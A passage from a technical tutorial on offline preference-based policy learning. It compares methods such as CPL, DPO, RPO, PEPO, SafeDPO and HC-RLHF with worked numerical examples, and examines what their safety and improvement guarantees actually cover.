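This is the Bradley-Terry formula with advantages in place of rewards.

The next step removes A* from the formula. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus of −β log π(a | s) to each reward, which keeps the policy somewhat random. The best policy in a state then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/β). The probabilities must add up to 1, so we divide by the sum of these terms over all actions. With the bonus included, V*(s) is exactly β times the logarithm of that sum, which gives

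π*(a | s) = exp( (Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / β ), and therefore A*(s, a) = β log π*(a | s).

For two actions with Q* values of 1 and 0 and β = 1, V* is about 1.31. The actions' advantages are −0.31 and −1.31, and their probabilities are 73% and 27%. Even the better action has a negative advantage because V* includes the bonus for randomness.

CPL substitutes the policy being trained for π* and minimises the average over the dataset of

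−log σ( β Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁺ | sₜ⁺) − β Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ⁻ | sₜ⁻) ).

### One pair of clips

For example, two clips of a robot arm might start from the same position. In the preferred clip, the arm moves towards a drawer and then grips the handle. In the rejected clip, it moves away and then stops. Before training, the policy gives "towards" and "away" a probability of 50% each. It gives "grip" a probability of 40% after the arm moves towards the drawer, and "stop" 80% after it moves away.

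With β = γ = 1, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first clip is the product of that clip's action probabilities divided by the sum of the two clips' products. That is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or 33%, and the loss is −log 0.33 = 1.10. If training changes "towards" to 80%, "away" to 20%, and both "grip" and "stop" to 50%, the products become 0.4 and 0.1, the predicted chance rises to 80%, and the loss falls to 0.22.

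A very different policy has the same loss. It gives "towards" 8%, "away" 2%, and the remaining 90% to swinging the arm into the table, a motion that appears in no clip. The products are now 0.04 and 0.01, and their ratio is the same as before.

Hejna and colleagues recognise that a dataset usually has far fewer comparisons than state-action pairs, so many policies minimise the loss equally well. Some of these policies favour actions that are absent from the dataset. To address this, they multiply the rejected clip's sum by a weight λ between 0 and 1, so that lowering the probabilities of both clips together raises the loss.

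| Policy | Product for preferred clip | Product for rejected clip | Loss | Loss with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.10 | 1.43 |
| Trained, recorded actions only | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Trained, 90% on an unseen action | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 1.25 |

With the weight, the policy that swings the arm into the table has a much higher loss than the one that uses recorded actions, but a lower loss than the original policy, which never swings the arm. The weight distinguishes between policies that fit the labels equally well, but it doesn't prevent a dangerous policy from having a lower loss than the original.

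### What CPL's theory and experiments support

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy if labellers follow the regret model and the number of comparisons is unlimited. For finite data, they prove that the learned policy is optimal for some reward function. This is a weak guarantee, because any policy π that gives every action some probability is optimal, in the maximum-entropy sense, for the reward β log π(a | s). That includes the policy that swings the robot's arm into the table.

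Their main experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. For each task, policies with a success rate of about 50% produced 2,500 episodes, and the researchers compared 64-step clips from these episodes. They tested CPL against P-IQL, which fits a reward to the preferences, then applies an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. With one comparison for every two clips, CPL did better in five of the six tasks when the policies received object positions, and about as well in most tasks when they received images. Training from images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 with P-IQL. CPL also beat policies that imitated only the best recorded episodes, so it improved on the data rather than only filtering it.

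Two features of the test favoured good results. The labels came from regret calculated with a nearly perfect policy, so they matched CPL's assumption that preferences depend on regret. The reported success rates are also the highest averages reached during training, and someone with only offline data would not know when to stop training to get them.

Results were mixed when Hejna and colleagues used 100 or 500 human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots. CPL scored higher than P-IQL on one hopping dataset (109.1 against 88.6) but lower on one walking dataset (48.3 against 71.6). They suspect that the person who labelled the walking data followed fixed rules that did not match regret. Such a mismatch can make the policy worse without affecting the loss in any visible way.

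### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to language models. It starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, in which each response's probability is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x),

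where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ).

Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which each clip has one step and both clips start from the same state. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the step is the whole response. DPO's loss includes the reference policy π₀ because DPO uses a KL penalty in place of basic CPL's entropy bonus. CPL can also use the KL penalty.

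A policy trained with DPO can make the same mistake as one trained on a faulty reward model. In the earlier example, the reference policy gave a flawed answer 1% of the time, and that answer's true reward was one point below the sound answer's. Suppose labellers compare the two answers eight times. By chance, the flawed answer wins at least five comparisons in about 4% of such datasets. If it wins exactly five, DPO's implicit reward for the flawed answer is ln(5/3) = 0.51 points higher than for the sound one. With β = 0.1, the probability that the policy gives the flawed answer rises from 1% to 63%.

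### Why a lower loss does not mean a better policy

When DPO training starts, the policy equals the reference policy and the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.69, however good or bad the policy is. A lower loss means the policy's changes agree better with the labels, but it does not measure how the policy behaves on responses outside those pairs.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, so its average reward is 0.675. The dataset holds a single comparison, in which a beat b. DPO can minimize its loss by setting the probability of b to zero, no matter how it divides the rest between a and c. One such solution gives a and c a probability of 0.5 each, which lowers the average reward to 0.5 even though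 the comparison was labeled correctly.

Changing β does not remove this solution, because the KL penalty enters the loss only through the responses in the recorded pair. In DPO runs on language models, Liu and colleagues observed that the probability of the preferred responses in the data fell substantially during training, so some of that probability must have moved to other responses.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained four language models of 7 to 34 billion parameters with DPO and compared the quality of their answers with that of the initial models' answers. In every case, DPO's win rate rose at first and then dropped as training continued. They add that stopping when the loss on held-out pairs is lowest is unreliable, because this loss is only loosely related to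 the quality of the answers the model generates.

Neither CPL nor DPO estimates whether the new policy performs better than the old one, and neither has a rule for keeping the old one when the evidence is weak, so even a single comparison changes the policy.

### Adding a supervised loss

Liu and colleagues derive a repair from the same worst-case reasoning as FREEHAND. Their theoretical algorithm looks for the policy that solves

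maximise over π: min over r of [ η · ( E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ) + L(r) ].

Here E_π and E_base are expectations over the responses of the new policy and of a chosen base policy, and L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the labels under reward r. The minimizing reward function fits the labels fairly well but gives the new policy a low reward relative to the base policy. FREEHAND restricts reward functions to a confidence set, whereas this objective allows any reward function in the class and penalizes a poor fit to the labels.

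Under certain conditions on the class of reward functions, the maximum and minimum can change places. The problem then reduces to minimising

DPO loss + ηβ · E_base[ −log π(y | x) ].

The second term is the supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains the policy to give the base policy's responses. Engineers can therefore add it to DPO without training an adversary. Liu and colleagues call the result RPO and use the preferred responses in the dataset as the base policy's responses. In the example with three responses, the extra term moves all the probability to response a, which gives an average reward of 1.

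The main theorem compares the result π̂ with any target policy π_tar. If the true rewards lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_tar) − J(π̂) ≤ [ √6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL(π_tar ‖ π₀) ] / (4√N).

N is the number of comparisons, and C is the coverage factor from FREEHAND's bound, with the base policy as the reference distribution. ι is the square root of a logarithm that grows with 1/δ and the size of the reward class. The theorem assumes that the class includes the true reward, that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the data cover the target. The bound also holds for RPO if the maximum and minimum can be swapped, as they can for linear rewards, and if training finds the exact optimum.

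This could limit the loss relative to the initial policy. If that policy is both the target and the base, C and the KL term are zero, but the remaining margin is still large. With R = 1 and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 takes at least 21,000 comparisons, even if we ignore the size of the reward class. With R = 5, it takes over two billion to guarantee a loss of at most 0.5, which is the same share of the range.

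The supervised loss cannot correct a misleading label either. If a has a reward of 1 and b has a reward of 0.5, a labeller prefers b 38% of the time. When that happens, RPO moves all the probability to b, and the average reward falls from 0.675 to 0.5. In this small example, RPO therefore returns a policy worse than the reference in 38% of datasets.

In the experiments, GPT-4 compared how models with about 7 billion parameters responded to 150 prompts. The table covers the two model families that Liu and colleagues trained.

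| Comparison | Mistral-based model | Gemma-based model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO against the initial model | 77.3% | 67.3% |
| RPO against the initial model | 79.0% | 71.7% |
| RPO against DPO | 56.0% | 54.0% |

RPO and DPO both won most of their comparisons with the initial model. Chance could explain RPO's small advantage over DPO in either family, although RPO also scored higher on two public chat benchmarks. Each win rate comes from one trained model, so it doesn't show how often training on another dataset would produce a worse model.

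### Training an ensemble without knowing where the data came from

Barla and colleagues object that earlier fixes require knowing either the distribution that produced the recorded responses or a policy that this distribution covers well. A pool of models including GPT-4 wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and outsiders cannot obtain GPT-4's probabilities. RPO's loss can still use the recorded responses as samples, but the theorem requires the user to choose a base policy that the data cover.

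Their method, PEPO, obtains pessimism from disagreement between policies:

1. Divide the comparisons into L separate subsets.
2. Train a policy on each subset with a version of the DPO loss that allows for ties. The tie probability expresses uncertainty about which response is better.
3. Give each response the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives it, reduced further if the tie probability is high.
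4. Rescale these values so that they add up to 1.

Suppose three policies give response a probabilities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.55, response b 0.30, 0.05 and 0.40, and response c 0.10, 0.45 and 0.05. Leaving out the adjustment for ties, PEPO takes the lowest probability for each response, which is 0.50 for a and 0.05 for b and c. After rescaling these to sum to 1, it produces response a about 83% of the time and the other two about 8% each. Response c ends up with a low probability even though one policy gave it 0.45.

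A language model has too many possible responses to add up all their probabilities, so PEPO uses rejection sampling. It draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability equal to the value from step 3 divided by the probability that policy assigns to the response. In the example, it accepts 60% of draws. When the policies disagree strongly, it may need many draws to produce an answer.

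The theorem covers finite lists of prompts and responses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall from any target policy is at most of the order of

√( C* · e^R · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ) / N ),

leaving out constants and smaller factors. Here |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses, and C* is the average of π_tar(y | x)² / π_data(y | x), summed over responses, where π_data is the distribution that produced the data. C* depends only on how well the data cover the target. The corresponding factor for DPO takes the worst case over all policies. A response that appears once in a million can therefore make DPO's factor enormous, even if no sensible policy would ever give it.

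The theorem measures performance as true reward minus the KL penalty. The penalty is zero for the initial policy, so taking that policy as the target limits how much reward the new policy can lose. But the limit is a rate with unspecified constants, and |A|² is extremely large for a language model, so the theorem gives no usable margin. It also requires a large ensemble, such as 43 policies for 1,000 prompts with ten possible responses each and δ = 0.05.

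In practice, Barla and colleagues tune the ensemble size and tie probabilities. Their large experiments also replace rejection sampling with a faster token-by-token approximation that the theorem does not cover. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, exact rejection sampling won 73% of comparisons with the initial model after one epoch (one pass through the data) and 69% after three. The approximation won 68% and 65%. PEPO largely avoided the decline seen with DPO, which is good evidence that the ensemble helps. As with RPO, the evidence consists of average win rates.

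### PreSa: preferences with safety labels

Some contrastive methods add safety labels. "Safe" here has its second sense, that expected harm stays within a limit, and none of these methods guarantees that the new policy will perform at least as well as the old one. PreSa, Gong and colleagues' method, trains on pairs of clips labeled to show which clip did the task better and whether each clip was safe.

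PreSa scores a clip τ by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under the reference:

ψ(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ β log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) ).

It then compares this score with the average z over recorded clips. With y = 1 for a safe clip and y = −1 for an unsafe one, σ(y · (ψ(τ) − z)) is the probability that the policy "classifies" the clip correctly. The training problem is

minimise the CPL loss, subject to an average correct-classification probability of at least q.

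PreSa uses a multiplier that raises the weight of the safety condition while the policy violates it and lowers that weight once the policy satisfies the condition. The method needs neither a reward model nor a cost model.

Gong and colleagues tested it on DSRL, a benchmark for safe offline control, using 10,000 pairs of clips and labels calculated from the true rewards and costs. They scaled costs so that anything above 1 exceeded the limit. The table summarises the 17 tasks for which they list results.

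| Method | Tasks with average cost above 1 | Reward in SafetyGym | Reward in BulletGym | Reward in MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 3 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Imitation of safe clips | 10 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Learned reward and cost models | 12 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Imitation of safe episodes, using true costs | 4 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

PreSa met the cost limit most often, usually with some loss of reward. Imitating whole episodes known to be safe did nearly as well, but it requires knowing the true cost of each episode.

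The results also depended on the settings. In BallRun, raising one penalty strength from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the average cost from 0.10 to 2.80, and raising it again to 0.8 lowered the cost to 0.12. Gong and colleagues describe the method as robust to these settings, but a user without access to the true costs could not have seen that 0.6 was a bad choice. Raising q lowered costs more consistently, but q is not a probability of safe behaviour. In DroneCircle, the average cost was still 1.13 with q = 0.85.

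In a driving simulator with human labels, evaluators judged 87% of PreSa's behaviour safe at an intersection and 83% safe in U-turns, compared with 80% and 73% for CPL trained on people's overall preferences. Each percentage comes from about 30 drives. If four of 30 independent drives are unsafe, the true unsafe rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

Gong and colleagues also prove that the average classification probability on the dataset is close to its true average with high probability, and conclude that a policy that passes will remain safe in use. This does not follow, because the true average is still taken over clips from the distribution that produced the data. Suppose a policy reduces the probability of every recorded action by a factor of ten and moves the removed probability to an unrecorded, dangerous action. For clips of equal length, every score and the average z fall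 by the same amount, so neither the CPL loss nor the safety condition changes.

### PREFINE and SafeDPO

*PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy that already performs well and tries to reduce its expected cost to a threshold without changing its expected return. The data are safe episodes with high rewards and a smaller number of unsafe ones. DPO needs two actions in the same state, but safe and unsafe episodes rarely pass through identical states. PREFINE therefore samples an action a′ from the current policy in each recorded state. It treats a′ as worse than a recorded action from a safe episode and better than one from an unsafe episode.

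Write Δ(s, a, b) for log(π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)) − log(π(b | s)/π₀(b | s)). The loss is

−E_safe[ log σ(β · Δ(s, a, a′)) + λ log π(a | s) ] − E_unsafe[ log σ(β · Δ(s, a′, a)) ],

where a is the recorded action and λ is now the weight of a supervised loss like RPO's.

The invented comparisons are often wrong. By Verma and colleagues' measure, the share of mismatched labels fell from about 70% to 62% during early training in one running task, and from 54% to 38% in a walking task. The supervised term limits the damage, and performance collapsed when they removed it. Across 12 DSRL tasks, they report that PREFINE reduced constraint violations and catastrophic failures by 60% to 92% while keeping the original performance. A 60% reduction could mean going from 50 violations per 100 episodes to 20, which may still be far too many.

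Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, adapt DPO to language-model data that record which response is more helpful and whether each is safe. Before training, SafeDPO changes the pairs according to three rules:

- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair.
- If only the rejected response is safe, swap the two.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

Training then uses the DPO loss, but subtracts a margin m from the difference inside σ when one response is safe and the other is not. The margin keeps the pair's gradient weight from shrinking too soon. If the implicit reward of the safe response is already 2 points higher, ordinary DPO gives the pair 12% of the maximum gradient weight, while setting m = 5 raises that to 95%.

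Kim and colleagues aim to give every unsafe response a probability of zero, whereas most related methods limit only the expected cost. They prove that their objective has the same optimal solution as the problem with this hard constraint, and that the margin does not change that solution. They assume that, for every prompt, the reference model gives safe responses at least some fixed minimum probability.

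The result describes the ideal optimum, not a model trained on finite data. If a harmful response appears only in pairs where both responses are harmful, SafeDPO discards all the evidence against it. If it appears in no pair at all, SafeDPO, like DPO, has no evidence against it. The experiments use models of up to 13 billion parameters and the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K dataset, which has about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Kim and colleagues report substantially safer responses with competitive helpfulness.

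### Average cost and the probability of failure

A policy with a lower average cost can still exceed the cost limit often. Gong and colleagues average each DSRL result over three cost limits and three random seeds, so each figure combines nine evaluations. PreSa's average of 0.96 on one navigation task counts as safe, but the average would be the same if eight evaluations exceeded the limit at 1.05 and the ninth was 0.20.

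PreSa, PREFINE and SafeDPO do not calculate a bound on the probability of failure, meaning the share of datasets from which a method returns a policy whose expected cost is too high. A low probability of failure also would not show that the policy is at least as useful as the baseline. In DSRL's BallCircle task, for instance, PreSa's average cost was 0.03, but its reward was 0.22, compared with 0.74 for a policy that imitated all the recorded data.

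## How does a held-out safety test give a guarantee?

A held-out safety test keeps the old policy when the evidence for the new one is weak, a step that none of the contrastive methods includes. It can follow any training method, and it limits the chance of returning a bad policy even if training went badly.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes a family of algorithms that give such guarantees and calls them Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a limit δ and a function g that is positive when a policy is unacceptable. A Seldonian algorithm A must satisfy

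Pr( g(A(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For policy improvement, g(π) = J(π₀) − J(π), so g is positive when the new policy is worse than the baseline. For a limit on harm, g is the expected cost minus the threshold τ. The definition covers any algorithm that meets the condition, including some that tune a robot's controller while avoiding unsafe states. The usual design, which grew out of High Confidence Policy Improvement, has four steps:

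1. Split the data at random into a training part D_c and a held-out part D_s.
2. Use D_c in any way at all to produce one candidate policy π_c.
3. Use D_s to compute an upper bound U on g(π_c), by a method that gives too low a bound with probability at most δ.
4. Return π_c if U ≤ 0. Otherwise return the baseline or "No Solution Found", which counts as acceptable.

The held-out part has to be large enough for good candidates to pass. If the candidate's true gain is a tenth of the standard deviation of the test scores, a test at δ = 0.05 needs about 620 held-out examples to accept it 80% of the time. If the gain is half as large, the test needs four times as many examples.

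### Why the chance of failure is at most δ

The algorithm fails only if the candidate is unacceptable (g(π_c) > 0) but still passes the test (U ≤ 0). In that case U is below g(π_c), so the bound is wrong.

Now fix the training data. This also fixes π_c, apart from any random choices in training that have nothing to do with D_s. Because D_s is independent of D_c, it is still a fresh random sample. For any fixed policy, the bound is wrong with probability at most δ, so

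Pr( failure | D_c ) ≤ Pr( U < g(π_c) | D_c ) ≤ δ.

This is true for every possible D_c, so the overall probability of failure is at most δ as well.

The argument doesn't depend on how step 2 produced the candidate. A wrong reward model, an optimiser that stopped early or misleading training labels make the candidate more likely to fail the test, but they don't raise the limit on mistaken passes.

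A random split does not always make the training and test sets independent. Preference datasets often contain several pairs that share a prompt or a clip, and training a candidate on one of these pairs gives it information about the others. Engineers should keep all pairs with the same prompt or clip on the same side of the split. They also have to account for related records within the test set, because a thousand labels on ten clips contain much less information than a thousand labels on separate clips.

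### Reusing the test data

The proof fails if the candidate depends on the held-out data D_s. Fixing the candidate then also restricts which held-out samples are possible, since the candidate may have been chosen because those samples happened to favour it.

Suppose engineers have 20 small changes to a model, each of which makes it very slightly worse. The held-out data contain 100 independent comparisons relevant to each change, and a change passes if it wins at least 59. If the engineers use the training data to pick one change to test, it passes about 4% of the time. If they test all 20 on the held-out data and keep any that passes, the chance of accepting at least one harmful change is close to 60%.

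They can still test several candidates if they plan for it. Testing each of 20 candidates at δ/20 keeps the total chance of a mistaken pass below δ, because the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances. The extra data needed are moderate. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound for averages of independent scores between a and b, adds a margin of

(b − a) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

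to the average of n scores. Going from δ = 0.05 to 0.05/20 doubles the logarithm, so the test needs twice as many examples for the same margin.

This correction works even if the engineers build each new candidate after learning that the last one failed, provided they learn nothing else from the test. Because they stop at the first pass, the training data alone determine which candidate they would try after each number of failures. The correction for 20 candidates therefore covers every candidate they could test. But if the engineers see the scores, or read the examples on which a candidate did badly, the held-out data could lead them to any of far more than 20 candidates.

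Splitting the data also means that learning and testing each get only part of it. Cho and colleagues report that data splitting and multiple testing often lead to unstable choices of policy or tests that are too weak to approve good ones. Their method, SNPL, uses the entire dataset for both steps. It makes the learning step stable, meaning that no single record can greatly affect which policy it chooses. A stable choice cannot closely follow chance patterns in the data, so a corrected bound remains valid. Reusing test data is therefore acceptable in an algorithm designed for it, but not in an ordinary training run followed by an ordinary test.

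### Testing for improvement with comparisons

Tse and colleagues combine training with a safety test in POSTPI (Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement). They state that it meets the requirement for safe policy improvement using only a preference dataset, and they support this with theory and experiments. They report that POSTPI reliably provided the guarantee in experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks.

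A guarantee about the true reward is harder to obtain than one about a learned reward, because the bound has to account for uncertainty about people's preferences.

Standard statistics offer a general way to do this, which is separate from POSTPI's own algorithm. Suppose the true return of an episode is w · f(τ), where f(τ) lists some features of the episode and w holds their unknown weights. The gain of the candidate over the baseline is then w · d, where d is the difference between the two policies' average features. The test fits the weights ŵ to the held-out comparisons alone and computes

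ŵ · d − z · √( dᵀ I⁻¹ d ), where I = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · xᵢxᵢᵀ.

xᵢ is the difference in features between the two clips in pair i, and pᵢ is the fitted probability of the label. The matrix I measures how much information the labels carry about each weight. It contains differences within pairs, unlike the matrix in AdvPO, so a feature that is the same in both clips adds no information. z is 1.64 for 95% confidence. The test accepts the candidate if the result is at least zero.

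For example, suppose a candidate drives 0.6 units further and has 0.2 more collisions per episode than the baseline. The weights estimated from the held-out labels are 1 for distance, with a standard error of 0.1, and −2 for collisions, with a standard error of 0.6. If the two errors are independent, the estimated gain is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and its standard error is 0.13. The lower bound is about −0.02, so the candidate fails the test and the baseline stays in place. With twice as many comparisons of the same kind, the standard error would drop to 0.095, the bound would rise to 0.04 and the candidate would pass. Collisions account for 80% of the variance in the first case, so extra comparisons between clips with different numbers of collisions would reduce the standard error the most.

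This test assumes that the features include everything that matters to the labellers, that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, and that there are enough labels for the normal approximation. The features must also come from prior knowledge or the training data, never from the held-out labels.

The test also needs a value for d. Language models can generate responses safely, but other candidates must be run in a simulator or have their features estimated from recorded episodes by importance sampling, and either option introduces another error. If the bound on the reward and the bound on d each fail with probability at most 0.025, they both hold with probability at least 95%. However, importance weights can make the bound on d too wide for any candidate to pass, as they do in long tasks with recorded rewards.

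A confidence set of rewards, like the one in FREEHAND, doesn't require a held-out split. If the set contains the true reward, the bounds computed from it hold for every policy the algorithm could pick. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2025) trains a language model against the least favourable reward model in such a set and proves high-probability bounds on its regret. The method keeps collecting preferences on the new policy's responses, so it does not solve the offline problem.

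Holding out data helps because the bound only has to be correct for one policy. With ten features, a set that covers all weights at 95% confidence extends 4.3 standard errors in every direction, while a one-sided test of a single gain uses 1.64. The set therefore needs about seven times as many comparisons to reach the same margin, or about 46 times as many with 100 features. Even a test on half of the data can be much more precise than a confidence set built from all of it.

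### Limiting expected harm in language models

High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), the method of Chittepu and colleagues, uses the Seldonian design to limit harm instead of comparing the new policy with a baseline. It builds on Safe RLHF, a method from 2023 that collects separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. One set of labels trains a reward model r̂ and the other trains a cost model C, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Safe RLHF then looks for the policy that solves

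maximise E[r̂(x, y)], subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0 and a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy.

Safe RLHF uses separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a very helpful answer cannot make up for a harmful one inside a single reward. But it checks the cost limit on samples during training and has no final test, so it does not bound the chance that the trained model exceeds that limit.

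HC-RLHF makes two changes. During training, it replaces the cost limit with a stricter one,

mean of C + K · (standard deviation of C) ≤ τ,

where

K = 4 · t_B / √B + 2 · t_n / √n.

B is the number of samples in each training batch and n is the number of held-out prompts. The values t_B and t_n come from Student's t distribution with B − 1 and n − 1 degrees of freedom. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment. The extra term makes the candidate more likely to pass the final test. It also accounts for the algorithm's repeated checks of the limit on the same training data, which can make a policy look safer than it is.

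After training, the candidate answers the n held-out prompts and the cost model scores its answers. The safety test computes

U = mean of C + t_n · s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores, and returns the candidate only if U ≤ τ. Held-out human labels play no part in this test.

The limit used in training can be much stricter than the test's. If B = 64, n = 4,000, δ = 0.1 and the costs have a standard deviation of 5, the test requires a mean cost about 0.1 below τ, but training requires it to be 3.4 below. Nearly all of the 3.4 margin comes from the first term in K, which depends on the batch size. HC-RLHF could therefore produce much safer answers for a reason largely unrelated to the held-out test.

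Including the standard deviation in the limit also has a side effect. To satisfy it, the algorithm subtracts the following penalty from the reward of each response:

λ · [ C + K · (C² − 2mC) / (2s) ],

where m is the mean cost and λ is a multiplier that grows while the policy violates the limit. For most responses, a higher cost brings a higher penalty. But responses with unusually low costs also increase the spread, so the penalty starts to rise again once the cost is more than s/K below the mean. In the example with 64 samples per batch, this happens about 7 points below the mean. Training would then favour an answer with a cost 7 points below average over an equally helpful one that is 10 points below.

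### The proof and its conditions

Chittepu and colleagues prove that HC-RLHF has probability at most δ of returning a policy whose expected cost is above the limit τ. They use the general argument, with the t bound as U. Their published algorithm compares the bound with zero, which is correct only when τ = 0. For any other limit, the user has to subtract τ from the scores first. Otherwise, a model with a mean cost of −1 could pass when the limit is −4.

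The t bound's normal approximation is usually good with thousands of prompts, but it can fail when very high costs are rare. Suppose a model's answers have a cost of 120 on 1% of prompts and −1 on the rest, for an average of 0.21. With 100 held-out prompts, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of the high-cost prompts. Every score is then −1 and the standard deviation is zero, so the unsafe model passes. Its chance of passing is therefore 37%, although δ = 0.1 is meant to limit it to 10%. With 1,000 prompts, the chance falls to about 7%.

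Hoeffding's inequality avoids this approximation, and Chittepu and colleagues show how to use it in place of the t-test. It requires a known range for the costs, and an ordinary neural network's scores have no known range unless they are clipped. If the range is −20 to 20, the margin with 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1 is 0.68, about seven times the t-test's margin in the earlier example.

The guarantee also requires the distribution of prompts to stay the same after the model is released. Suppose a model's answers have an average cost of −1 on ordinary prompts and 8 on attempts to trick it. If 5% of prompts are such attempts, the overall average is −0.55 and the model can pass. If their share rises above about 11%, the same model exceeds the limit of 0. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that new phrasings and deliberate attacks can weaken the guarantee, and leave the problem for future work.

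### A guarantee about the cost model

The most serious limitation is that the theorem concerns the learned cost, not the harm people would see in the answers. Suppose the cost model scores every answer at −2, but 10% of the answers should score 25 because they contain a kind of harm it fails to recognise. The true average is 0.7, above the limit of zero, yet the model being tested passes every time. A larger test set would not fix this, because it would only make the estimate of the average learned cost more precise.

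Training makes such errors more likely to matter because it searches for helpful answers with low cost scores, and an answer can score low because the cost model misses its harm. The proof allows for any search on the training data, but it covers only the function that the test measures, which here is the same cost model used in training. Gong and colleagues add that errors in learned rewards and costs accumulate over the many steps of a control task, so the problem may be worse for robots than for language models.

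Asking people to judge the candidate's answers to the held-out prompts would remove the dependence on the cost model. If they found no harmful answers to 299 independently drawn prompts, the user could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers are harmful by the judges' standard. This approach requires new labels for every candidate, which the offline setting is meant to avoid.

Even a perfect fit to the preference labels does not fix the meaning of a cost of zero, because comparisons leave the overall level of the costs undetermined. Safe RLHF deals with this by also recording whether each response is harmful. It adds terms to the loss that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, for example

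−log σ(s · C(x, y)), where s = 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one.

Zero is then roughly the cost at which a labeller is equally likely to call a response harmful or harmless. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out and train on comparisons alone, so where zero falls on their cost scale depends on details such as the network's starting values. The formal guarantee still holds for the model's scores, but a mean cost below zero does not by itself show that the responses are acceptable.

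A simple remedy is to run the baseline on the same held-out prompts and test the difference in cost between the two policies. The unknown level then cancels, and the test shows whether the candidate is more harmful than the baseline according to the cost model. The difference may also vary less than either policy's costs. For example, if each policy's costs have a standard deviation of 5 and their correlation is 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference is about 3.2. But this test is only useful if the baseline's level of harm is acceptable.

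### How HC-RLHF compared with Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters with both methods, using the same reward and cost models. HC-RLHF gave fewer harmful answers, based on scores from those reward and cost models. When both methods gave safe answers, HC-RLHF's had the higher learned reward in 70% of cases for a Llama model and 92% for a Qwen model.

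The gain in reward is surprising because a stricter limit leaves fewer policies to choose from, so it cannot raise the best achievable value of the same training objective. The difference probably comes from how the training runs went, not from the stricter limit.

GPT-4 also compared answers from the two Llama models. It judged overall quality on prompts about topics such as crime and privacy, and helpfulness and harmlessness on 100 other prompts.

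| Criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, on safety-related prompts | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

The difference in helpfulness is too large to attribute to the choice of prompts. The evidence for a difference in harmlessness, HC-RLHF's main purpose, is weaker, because a gap at least this large would occur about one time in 15 if the methods were equally good. Both methods beat the starting model by wide margins. On harmlessness, HC-RLHF won 85% of its comparisons with that model and lost 7%.

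In another experiment, the researchers varied the threshold τ from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF both met the threshold at 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met it at −9 and −12. The researchers ran only one trial per threshold, so we can't estimate either method's failure rate from these results. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the held-out test from that of the stricter training limit. Running Safe RLHF with a lower limit and then applying the same safety test would show whether HC-RLHF's training method adds anything else.

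### Safe on average, unsafe on some prompts

A limit on average cost allows very safe answers to some prompts to make up for harmful answers to others. Suppose a model's answers have a cost of −1 on the 90% of prompts that are ordinary and 15 on the 10% that are dangerous. The average is 0.6, which breaks a limit of zero. Training could lower the average by making the answers to dangerous prompts safer, but it could also do so by making the answers to ordinary prompts more guarded. If the cost of those ordinary answers falls to −2, the average becomes −0.3. The model then satisfies the limit but is less useful, and its answers to dangerous prompts are as harmful as before.

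Peng and colleagues called this problem "safety compensation" in 2025 and proposed Rectified Policy Optimization in reply. Their method applies the limit to every prompt, so that

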